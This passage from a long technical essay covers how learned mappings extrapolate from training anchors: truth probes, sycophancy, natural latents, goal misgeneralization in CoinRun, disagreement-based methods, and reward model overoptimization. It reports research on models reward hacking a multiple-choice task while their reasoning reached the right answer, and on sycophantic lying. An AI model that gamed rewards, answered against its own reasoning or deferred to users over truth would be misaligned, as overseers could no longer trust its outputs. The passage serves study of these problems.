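The reporter was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in one layer of the model by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt. In these cases the truth and the model's output are supposed to agree, so the labels don't determine which of the two a probe will track. The researchers then tested the probes on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt, where the truth and the output differ.

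They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every pair wrongly gives 0. Probes trained to reproduce Bob's errors scored 0.53, and probes trained on correct labels and tested with Alice in the prompt scored 0.87. The best method averaged 0.79, which closed about three quarters of the gap between those two scores.

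Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer that gave nearly the best accuracy on questions like those in training. This rule needs no labels for hard questions, though they proposed it partly because they had seen the middle layers do better in these tests.

Training on a wider range of questions without labels gave worse results. Two methods look for a truth direction by comparing each statement with its negation. Both closed 54% of the gap when the researchers trained them on Alice's easy questions, but when trained on all the questions, one closed only 15% and the other 36%.

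Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect unusual cases. They measured how far a question's probe scores from all layers, taken together, were from the typical pattern for Alice's easy questions. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Such a detector can flag when a reporter is outside its anchored region, but it cannot supply the right answer.

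These results are encouraging about extrapolation from easy questions to hard ones, but the vault is a more difficult case. The quirky models had to produce correct answers whenever Alice was in the prompt, so a representation of the truth was readily available. The other thing the probe could have learned was the model's own output, whereas in the vault it is a prediction of what people would believe.

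### Probes on new kinds of statement

Newer studies test whether a probe for truth works on statements unlike those it was trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and applied them to negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In the model they focus on, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes from the fourth layer onward were almost perfect on plain sentences. But the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0 on negated sentences, which means they almost always ranked false sentences above true ones.

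One would expect this if the early probes detected whether the city is in the country, regardless of the "not". That rule and the rule "the sentence is true" both fit every plain sentence, but they give opposite answers for every negated one. Probes from the middle layers, trained on the same plain sentences, did well on both kinds. The same anchors can therefore lead to different rules, depending on what is easy to read from the layer.

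Probes also worked less well on statements that take several steps to check. For arithmetic and for counting cities in a longer list, probes could detect the truth only in later layers. Poulis and colleagues found that telling the model to assess correctness could improve transfer to simple factual statements.

A test of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user, comes closer to the human simulator. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked a model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a description of a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as sycophantic lying. They also trained probes on five other kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these carried over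 well to the other four, but its AUROC on sycophantic lying was only about 0.55.

A probe trained on all the datasets together, including the sycophantic answers, did well on every one, so a suitable direction exists. The narrower sets of anchors did not identify it, just as general text did not identify a map between embedding models that worked on DBpedia.

In another dataset, the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person. The user therefore expects false statements, so a true one counts as the lie. A probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectation would score near 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, which suggests that they tracked neither consistently.

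Ying and colleagues compute the cosine between a probe trained on one dataset and a probe trained on another, after weighting each direction by how much the test data vary along it. This weighted cosine explains 98% of the variation in how well probes carry over, compared with 56% for an ordinary cosine. The weighting matters because the data vary mainly along fewer than 100 of the model's 8,192 dimensions. But computing it requires a probe trained on the new dataset, so it cannot predict how well a probe will carry over to data that nobody can label.

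Two earlier studies also had differing results. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes for general-knowledge questions worked on each other's datasets, but probes mostly failed on new tasks. The paper calls most pairs of probes nearly orthogonal (at right angles), but it uses that term for any cosine below 0.5. Unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions would have a cosine much closer to zero, so some of these probes may have had a fair amount in common.

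By contrast, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself. This may be because the model doesn't represent the answers to many exam questions, which would make their labels little use for training a probe. The change of subject and format did less harm than a user's stated opinion did in the tests by Ying and colleagues. Failures caused by a user's opinion matter most for the vault, where the reporter has to separate what is true from what a person believes.

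### Natural latents

In the counterexamples to the vault proposals, a predictor's concepts may be very unlike a person's. Wentworth and Lorell are more optimistic, pointing out that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so babies must rule out nearly all possible meanings before they hear it. They also cite recognizable concepts inside neural networks and signs that different networks converge, though later measurements have weakened the evidence for convergence.

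Their theorem about translation assumes that the agents agree on the probabilities of two observables and that each agent's internal variable accounts for all the dependence between those observables. They call this second property *mediation*. A variable has *redundancy* if each observable alone determines it. A variable with both properties is a natural latent, and only a natural latent is guaranteed to have a translation.

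If each observable determines the first agent's variable, the two observables share that information. Everything they share has to pass through the second agent's variable, so that variable must also determine the first agent's variable. For the converse, the second agent could use either observable as its internal variable, since that trivially satisfies mediation. A variable that is guaranteed to be a function of whatever the second agent uses must therefore be a function of each observable.

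In the vault example, if the person's variable "the diamond is there" is a natural latent, any predictor that meets the theorem's conditions must contain it in some form, however strange the rest of its ontology. A direct translator then exists, but the theorem does not limit its complexity or show how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

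Natural latents don't always exist, and the interesting ones are usually approximate. The theorem allows for approximate ones by measuring errors in bits. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and the variable is whether heads came up more often than tails in the first batch. The second batch nearly always reveals this unless the coin is almost fair, and the remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias is uncertain about the variable by at most about 0.12 bits.

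An average of this kind can hide rare failures. Suppose the observables are the camera's picture and the reading of a scale under the pedestal, and one apparent diamond in 10,000 is a fake. Seeing the picture then leaves only about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is real. Redundancy nearly holds, but it fails in the cases where the direct translator and the human simulator disagree, and a search for good footage may select those cases.

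If the fakes also weigh the same as the diamond, the variable that meets both conditions exactly is "something on the pedestal looks and weighs like the diamond", which is what the human simulator would report. Observables that a fake cannot match, such as the result of a hardness test, could make the diamond itself a natural latent again if people and the predictor agree about how the test behaves.

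## A coin at the end of the level: where an extra anchor helps

In the vault, nobody can label the cases on which the two reporters disagree. In other problems, people could easily label such cases, but the training data contain none. A well-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game that researchers built to test how trained agents handle new levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes levels in which the agent starts at the far left and a coin lies at the far right, with stationary and moving obstacles in between. The agent earns a reward only by collecting the coin. A program generates each level from a number, so researchers can make as many levels as they like.

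In all of these levels, an agent earns the same reward whether its goal is "reach the coin" or "go right". Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels and tested it with the coin in random places. It still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent keeps its skills under the new conditions but uses them for the wrong goal.

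Since each level ends in a wall, the agent's goal could also have been to reach the wall. The researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Training also produced a critic, a network that estimates future reward, which gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. A coin in view did not discernibly change these values. One training run therefore produced two different wrong goals that both fitted every training level.

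In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies in its path. They think the trained agent's small advantage may come just from avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues then trained new agents with the coin moved to a random place in some of the training levels. Moving it in only 2% of the levels made the agents pursue it much more reliably, and moving it in more levels helped further. The agents had very little incentive in training to pursue the moved coins. If an agent that goes right picks up 59% of them anyway, seeking out the rest can raise its success rate in training by at most 0.8 percentage points (41% of 2%).

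The new positions don't have to cover the whole level. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could also find coins elsewhere. But a little variation is not always enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, then varied its position over a growing region around the corner. The agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. This may be because an agent that heads for the corner loses little when the cheese is only a few steps away.

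### Counting the goals that survive

Suppose that a spot in a level either has a coin or doesn't, and is either at the right end or not. A reward rule says whether each of these four kinds of spot pays, so there are 16 possible rules. The original levels show that a coin at the right end pays and that an empty spot elsewhere doesn't. Four rules fit: pay for the coin, pay for the right end, pay for either, or pay only for both together. The table counts the survivors as the agent gains experience, first for the two simple goals and then for all four rules:

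| Experience so far | "Coin" and "right end" | All four rules |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 original levels | 2 | 4 |
| 1,000 more levels of the same kind | 2 | 4 |
| A coin in the middle of a level pays | 1 | 2 |
| A right end without a coin doesn't pay | 1 | 1 |

The thousand extra levels don't rule out any of the surviving rules, because those rules all predict the same rewards in them. A single level with a moved coin can supply the last two rows if the agent visits the right end first and then goes back for the coin.

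An agent that learns by trial and error also needs the two goals to lead to different rewards. If the moved coin lies on the only path to the right, an agent that goes right collects it anyway and has no reason to change its behavior. In the tests by Armstrong and colleagues, the simple program collected more than half of the moved coins. A designer who knows about the ambiguity could make each level more useful by putting the coin in a side passage.

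### Multiple-choice questions whose answer is always A

The CoinRun agents were small networks that played one game, and the experiment is five years old. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created the same kind of ambiguity for language models. They turned 1,266 school maths problems into four-option questions in which option A was always correct. A model could then earn the full reward by solving the problems or by always choosing A. They tested the trained models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions.

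Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% of the answers right, compared with 82% when the training questions also had the correct answer in random positions. Like the CoinRun agent, which kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal, the models often worked out the right number in their written reasoning but chose A anyway. For Qwen2.5-3B, another language model acting as judge found this in 66% of answers, but an automatic check of the final number found it in only 19%.

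Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. They had the same ambiguous anchors as the others, so something in their design or earlier training must have favoured the intended goal. Size alone does not explain it, since Llama 3.1-8B is larger than several of the Qwen models and still learned to choose A. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how today's leading models would behave.

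Adding the missing kind of anchor afterwards helped only partly. Mishra and colleagues trained the models for another 200 steps with the correct answer in random positions, but only some recovered on maths questions. On 50 exam questions from other subjects, two of the three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time. The new anchors could not rule this out, because they all fit a rule such as "choose A unless the question is about maths".

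Training can also search for the decisive cases. An agent's regret on a level is the difference between the best possible reward and the reward it earned. Minimax-regret training minimizes the largest expected regret instead of maximizing the average reward, so a rare level in which going right misses the coin can strongly affect what the agent learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls the approach promising but says that current techniques do not prevent the problem in every case. These techniques also need a source of levels that includes the decisive ones, and a correct reward in those levels.

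### Training models to disagree

A designer will move the coin only after noticing that its position matters. Some methods use unlabelled data to look for such ambiguities automatically. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, illustrate their method, DivDis, with a program that must tell cows from camels. All the labelled photographs show cows on grass or camels on sand, so the program could go by the animal or by the background. The unlabelled photographs might also include cows on sand and camels on grass.

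DivDis trains one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. Write fᵢ for head i and ŷᵢ for its answer on the unlabelled photographs. The training minimizes

Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

with

L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = D_KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ) )

L_reg(fᵢ) = D_KL( p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y) )

D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The terms have different jobs:

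- L_xent is the usual classification loss on the labelled photographs, and it makes every head fit the anchors.
- L_MI is the mutual information between two heads on the unlabelled photographs. It is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's.
- L_reg keeps each head's share of "cow" answers close to a share p(y) that the user chooses. Without it, a head could call every unlabelled photograph a cow.

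The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count.

If the four combinations of animal and background are equally common, two heads that both use the background always agree, and their mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69. A background head and an animal head agree on half of the photographs and have zero mutual information. A head that always contradicts the background head also has a mutual information of about 0.69 with it, because either answer determines the other. Lee and colleagues chose this measure so that a head gains nothing by using the same feature and reversing the answer.

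After training, the method ranks the unlabelled photographs by Σ|fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|, the total difference between the heads' answers. A person labels the few photographs that rank highest, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right. One labelled photograph of a cow on sand is enough to choose between a head that classifies by the animal and one that classifies by the background.

The main test used photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the labelled set, every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Ordinary training got 7.0% right on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis got 82.4% with two heads and 16 extra labels. Two independently trained networks, with the better one chosen in the same way, got 36.0%, so most of the gain came from training the heads to differ.

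DivDis was less successful on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is the label and gender is a misleading clue. It scored 55.0% on the worst group, while the best rival method scored 81.1% when the researchers could tune it on that group. The labelled photographs in this test already included some exceptions to the misleading pattern, which the rival methods can use.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train their models one after another. The second model minimizes its loss on the labelled data plus a multiple of

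−log( p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) )

on the unlabelled data, where p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models would disagree if each drew its answer independently. On tissue images from a hospital outside the labelled data, this method, D-BAT, raised the accuracy of tumour detection from 80.3% to 93.1%.

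Armstrong and colleagues apply a similar idea to CoinRun, which they call concept extrapolation: extending an agent's learned concepts to new situations. Their agent explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward. An algorithm compared these levels with the training levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end and one for reaching the coin. A person looked at a typical image for each and picked the coin function. After further training on that function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% before.

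According to the paper, the agent uses no new reward information, but the person's choice is an anchor, placed exactly where the two candidates differ. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check the result. The agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, perhaps partly because it died on the way.

### How many labels disagreement saves

Asking for labels only where candidates disagree is an old idea in active learning, the study of learners that choose which examples people should label. If the intended mapping is in the map class and every label is correct, any answer that all the surviving candidates agree on must be right, because the intended mapping is one of those candidates.

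Suppose a program has to learn the temperature at which a room counts as too hot from 1,023 different unlabelled readings. The threshold can lie in any of 1,024 places. If the program always requests a label for the middle reading in the remaining range, it halves the candidates each time, so 10 labels are enough. If it takes the readings in random order and skips those whose labels it can already infer, it needs about 14 labels on average for a threshold near the middle.

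For map classes of limited complexity, the number of labels needed for an error rate ε grows roughly with log(1/ε), provided that the region of disagreement shrinks in step with the candidates' errors. Ordinary learning from randomly chosen labels generally needs a number that grows with 1/ε. The condition fails if, for example, there are 1,000 unlabelled levels and 1,000 rivals to "reach the coin", each differing from it in a different level. Each label then rules out only one rival, so excluding them all takes 1,000 labels. Bent rules such as quus can form a large set of rivals like this.

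Lee and colleagues prove a simpler bound for choosing among N heads with randomly chosen labels. If the best head's error rate is lower than the second best's by Δ, then

2(log 2N − log ŧ) / Δ²

labels are enough to find it with probability 1 − ŧ. For two heads with Δ = 0.5, as with the cows and camels, 36 labels give 95% certainty. With 20 heads the number is 54, but with two heads and Δ = 0.1 it is 877. Extra candidates are therefore cheap, while similar ones are expensive to tell apart.

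### When the right candidate is missing

The labels can only select a head that the training has produced. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, prove that a set of models can be very diverse and still contain nothing better than guessing. Two photographs are enough to see how:

| | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | Correct |
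|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | cow | camel | 2 of 2 |
| Model 1 | cow | cow | 1 of 2 |
| Model 2 | camel | camel | 1 of 2 |
| Model 3 | camel | cow | 0 of 2 |

No two models agree on more than one photograph, and none is right about both photographs. For n photographs, there can be 2n − 1 models like this. The methods work in practice because networks are biased towards certain features, which sometimes include the intended one. Benoit and colleagues found that using the second-best network instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and that no network was best on both datasets. They also found that training more than two models brought no meaningful improvement.

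In a harder test, Lee and colleagues joined four small images into one, so that any of the four predicted the label. With four heads, the best head for the most difficult image, a photograph, scored 53.4% when only the photograph was informative. Guessing gives 50%, and direct training scored 68.7%. If someone had intended the photograph to decide the label, choosing among these heads would have helped little, because a good candidate was missing.

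The unlabelled data also have to cover the region that matters. Pagliardini and colleagues joined a digit to a photograph of a car or a truck, so that either half predicted the label. Ordinary training relied on the digit and scored 50.0% on test images where only the vehicle predicted the label. D-BAT scored 73.3% with unlabelled images from the test distribution, but only 58.0% when the unlabelled images showed other subjects, such as frogs and cats, instead of vehicles.

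Even when the unlabelled images are of the right kinds, their proportions matter. Benoit and colleagues found that D-BAT works best when the misleading clue gives the wrong answer on every unlabelled image, while DivDis works best when it gives the wrong answer on half of them. At other proportions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. If the clue is right on every unlabelled image, neither method can do better than chance. The right mixture is hard to collect without already knowing what the misleading clue is.

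Models can also disagree without learning anything new. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails when it is easier to tell labelled images from unlabelled ones than to learn another feature. The second model can then agree with the first on images that look like the labelled ones and disagree on the rest, much as quus matches addition only for numbers below a certain size. Training also cannot maximize disagreement directly, so it uses a smoother loss instead. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that some of these losses are inconsistent, meaning that minimizing them may not maximize disagreement even with unlimited data.

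A different approach is to train one model for the worst case over a set of plausible test distributions, which avoids choosing among candidates. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that this raised accuracy on the bird photographs by 38.9% over ordinary training, with very little unlabelled data. The set must still include distributions like the one the model will be used on.

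Finally, somebody has to label the extra anchor, which is impossible if it is a perfect fake in the vault. In other cases the designers may not have decided what they want. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, which cannot be determined from the training.

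### Declining to answer

If nobody can label the disputed cases, a system can choose to answer only when all its candidates agree. It then makes no mistakes as long as the intended mapping is one of the candidates, but it may often decline to answer. Suppose each candidate outputs "yes" on half of the inputs and "no" on the rest, independently of the others. Two candidates then disagree on 50% of inputs, three on 75% and five on about 94%. If the map class permits any answer at any input, the surviving candidates agree only at the anchors, and the system never answers a new question.

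In practice, a system has only a few candidates and can decline to answer when their average prediction is too uncertain. Pagliardini and colleagues trained groups of four models on five classes of photograph and showed them unfamiliar objects. Ordinary groups often gave one class a probability above 0.9, while groups trained with D-BAT gave mostly probabilities below 0.7. D-BAT lowered accuracy on familiar photographs only slightly, from 92% to 91.2%. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) uses the same principle to detect unfamiliar aerial or satellite images. Its method blurs about 30% of the training images and trains several heads to disagree on the blurred images while classifying the clear ones correctly.

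A CoinRun agent can't decline to act, since it earns nothing by standing still. Armstrong and colleagues tested a compromise in which the agent maximized the average of the two candidate rewards, without asking anyone which was right. It collected the coin in 65.42% of levels, about 6 percentage points less than the agent that had the person's answer. Averaging works here because an agent can often collect the coin and still go to the right end. If one candidate rewarded the coin and the other penalized it equally, the average would give the agent no reason to approach or avoid it.

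Agreement is also weak evidence when the candidates share a flaw. Two classifiers that use only the background will both label a cow on sand a camel, and a system that relies on their agreement will give that wrong answer with confidence. An ensemble of reward models has the same weakness, which matters more when an optimizer searches for inputs that every model scores highly.

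## Optimizing against a learned reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers a language model gives to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which one they prefer. The reward model scores each answer, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers with higher scores. The comparisons are the anchors, and the reward model extends them to answers nobody has compared.

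Developers usually assume that people choose answer A over answer B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same amount to every answer to a prompt fits the comparisons equally well. This freedom is harmless, because it doesn't change which answer to that prompt scores highest. But an error that lifts some answers above better ones does harm, and a search for high scores tends to find it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe how strong optimization moves a language model towards answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. If the score rises while true quality falls, researchers call it overoptimization or reward hacking.

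### Picking the best of n

One simple way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose the quality of a model's answers to some prompt is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores all of them correctly except for one answer in 1,000, which has a quality of −2 and gets a score of 5. The table shows what happens to the chosen answer as n grows:

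| n | Chance that the chosen answer is an overrated one | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.74 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.35 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 5.00 | −2.00 |

The reward model is the same in every row. Its average error over all answers is only 0.007, and a developer who checks 100 random answers has about a 90% chance of finding no error. This check tests the reward model at n = 1, not at the n = 1,000 used in the search.

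### How quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI with language models of the GPT-3 series. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and defined its score, the gold score, as true quality. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, optimized a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score.

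They measured the amount of optimization by how far the optimized model π had moved from the initial model π₀. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written D_KL in the formulas for DivDis:

KL = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The sum runs over all answers y, and the logarithm is natural. If π never gives the worse half of π₀'s answers and gives each of the others twice as often, KL is log 2, or about 0.69.

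For best-of-n sampling, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. This formula follows from ranking all the answers by score on a scale u from 0 to 1. The initial model's answers are spread evenly over this scale, and the best of n has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹. KL is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which gives the formula.

With d as the square root of KL, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

- for best-of-n sampling, d(a − b·d)
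- for reinforcement learning, d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method of optimization. With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n formula gives:

| n | KL | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
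| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2 and falls to zero at d = a/b = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, and it predicted the new results well.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and the curves for single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy chose "A sponge" with n = 10, which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it chose an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it chose an answer about a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 was slightly higher than the sponge's.

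The gold score peaked and declined at a much higher KL under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n sampling. KL is a poor way to compare different methods of optimization because it can also rise through changes to the model that affect neither score. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score made the two methods look more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

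### More labels and larger reward models

In the tests by Gao and colleagues, the gold score declined more slowly with larger proxies, because b fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. More labels also raised the gold score, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. A single pass through 8,000 comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but four passes through the same 2,000 did no better than one, since repeating an anchor gives no new information about the mapping elsewhere.

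Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much optimization a given number of labels can support. In their theoretical model, the qualities of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain in quality is at most

σ √( 2 min{ KL, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the labels contain no information about any others. The best of m independent normal values is only about σ√(2 log m) above average, so the possible gain grows very slowly with M. If p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The most KL worth spending rises from about 7 to about 13.

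In their experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled the comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold score grew roughly as the square root of log M, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99 when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness. The theory assumes that a label for one answer gives no information about other answers. Real reward models generalize between answers, which makes larger gains possible but also produces systematic errors that a search can exploit.

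These results also give reasons to worry less about overoptimization. In the illustrative table, the best of three answers achieves more than half of the largest possible gain, and the best of ten achieves 83%. If a better reward model halves b, the largest gain doubles and the peak moves from n = 147 to n = 24 million, far more answers than anyone would normally generate for one prompt. When Gao and colleagues replaced a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the larger model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, so it didn't overoptimize sooner.

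A developer who stops before the peak can keep most of the benefit. But the proxy score keeps rising after the peak, so the developer needs some other measure of quality to find it.

### Why the gold score falls

Random errors in the scores are not enough to explain the decline. Suppose that the score is quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed around zero. The average quality of answers with score s is then

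s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.25, answers that score 3 have an average quality of 2.4. Their score is higher than their average quality, but answers with higher scores are still better on average.

The decline requires a different kind of error. Gao and colleagues think their proxies mostly failed on answers unlike those in the proxies' training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the reward model scores longer answers higher even where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues had seen optimized language models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

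*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that errors can also mislead a search even when they average zero at every level of quality. In its example, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The score has errors with a standard deviation of 2 for answers with a quality between −1 and 1, and is exact for all others. Among answers that score above 5, mediocre ones with large positive errors outnumber excellent ones by nearly 20,000 to one, and the average quality is about 0.36. Kwa and colleagues say that this average tends to 0 as the threshold rises. It actually tends to 1, because mediocre answers with a quality near 1 need the smallest errors to pass the threshold, but it still stays far below the score.

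### KL penalties

During reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of KL from the reward to keep the language model close to the initial one. In Gao and colleagues' tests, this penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the model moved, but at any given KL, the gold score was the same with or without it. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

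Kwa and colleagues prove that limiting KL can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Suppose that errors are the only source of very high scores, and that the initial model's answers score above t with probability 1/t². Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a million answers. If a new model gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 20 at a KL of only about 0.08. If it instead scores above a million once in every 100,000 answers, its average score rises by the same amount at a KL of about 0.00015. In both cases, at least 99% of the answers are no better than before.

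This can't happen if the scores are normally distributed, since a KL of 0.08 then allows a gain of at most 0.4 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent, neither is heavy-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises quality without limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers from the language model Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring text, and the best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Llama was so unlikely to write this text that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These models are small by current standards, and a stronger search might have found higher scores.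 Reward models without heavy tails can still be overoptimized, as the experiments with gold models show. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors that depend on quality.

Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes heavy tails, but it also hides real differences in quality beyond either limit. For example, an agent that trades stocks would have no more reason to avoid a huge loss than a moderate one if both received the minimum reward.

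### Choosing at random from the top answers

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the probability of each answer directly. It ranks the initial model's answers by score and chooses at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often the initial model gives them. Answers in the top fraction become 1/q times as likely as before, and all others get a probability of zero. If H(y) is the harm that answer y causes, and it is never negative, then

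Σ π(y) H(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ π₀(y) H(y)

so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the initial model. With q = 1%, it can rise by a factor of at most 100. If the initial model gives a disastrous answer once in a million times, the quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000. The proof assumes nothing about the reward model, so the bound holds even if every score is wrong.

In the earlier example, one answer in 1,000 was overrated, and all the overrated answers were in the top 1%. A quantilizer with q = 1% chooses one of them 10% of the time, and its answers have an average quality of 2.23. Like this quantilizer, best-of-100 sampling makes no answer more than 100 times as likely, but its answers had an average quality of 2.08. With q = 0.1%, the quantilizer would choose only overrated answers, with an average quality of −2.

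The bound offers little protection unless the initial model rarely gives harmful answers. If one in 50 of its answers is harmful, a factor of 100 allows every answer to be harmful. The bound can also weaken over a series of decisions. If a quantilizer with q = 1% chooses each step of a two-step plan separately, a particular harmful plan can become 10,000 times as likely.

Limiting harm doesn't guarantee any benefit either. Kwa and colleagues consider a model that gives only answers scoring above a threshold, which amounts to quantilizing. If errors are independent of quality and their distribution has a sufficiently heavier tail than that of quality, the average quality of these answers returns to the initial model's average as the threshold rises. Quantilizing still has an advantage over a KL penalty, because it can't make rare answers millions of times more likely. The model with a KL of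 0.00015 made the answers it favoured ten million times more likely.

### Ensembles of reward models

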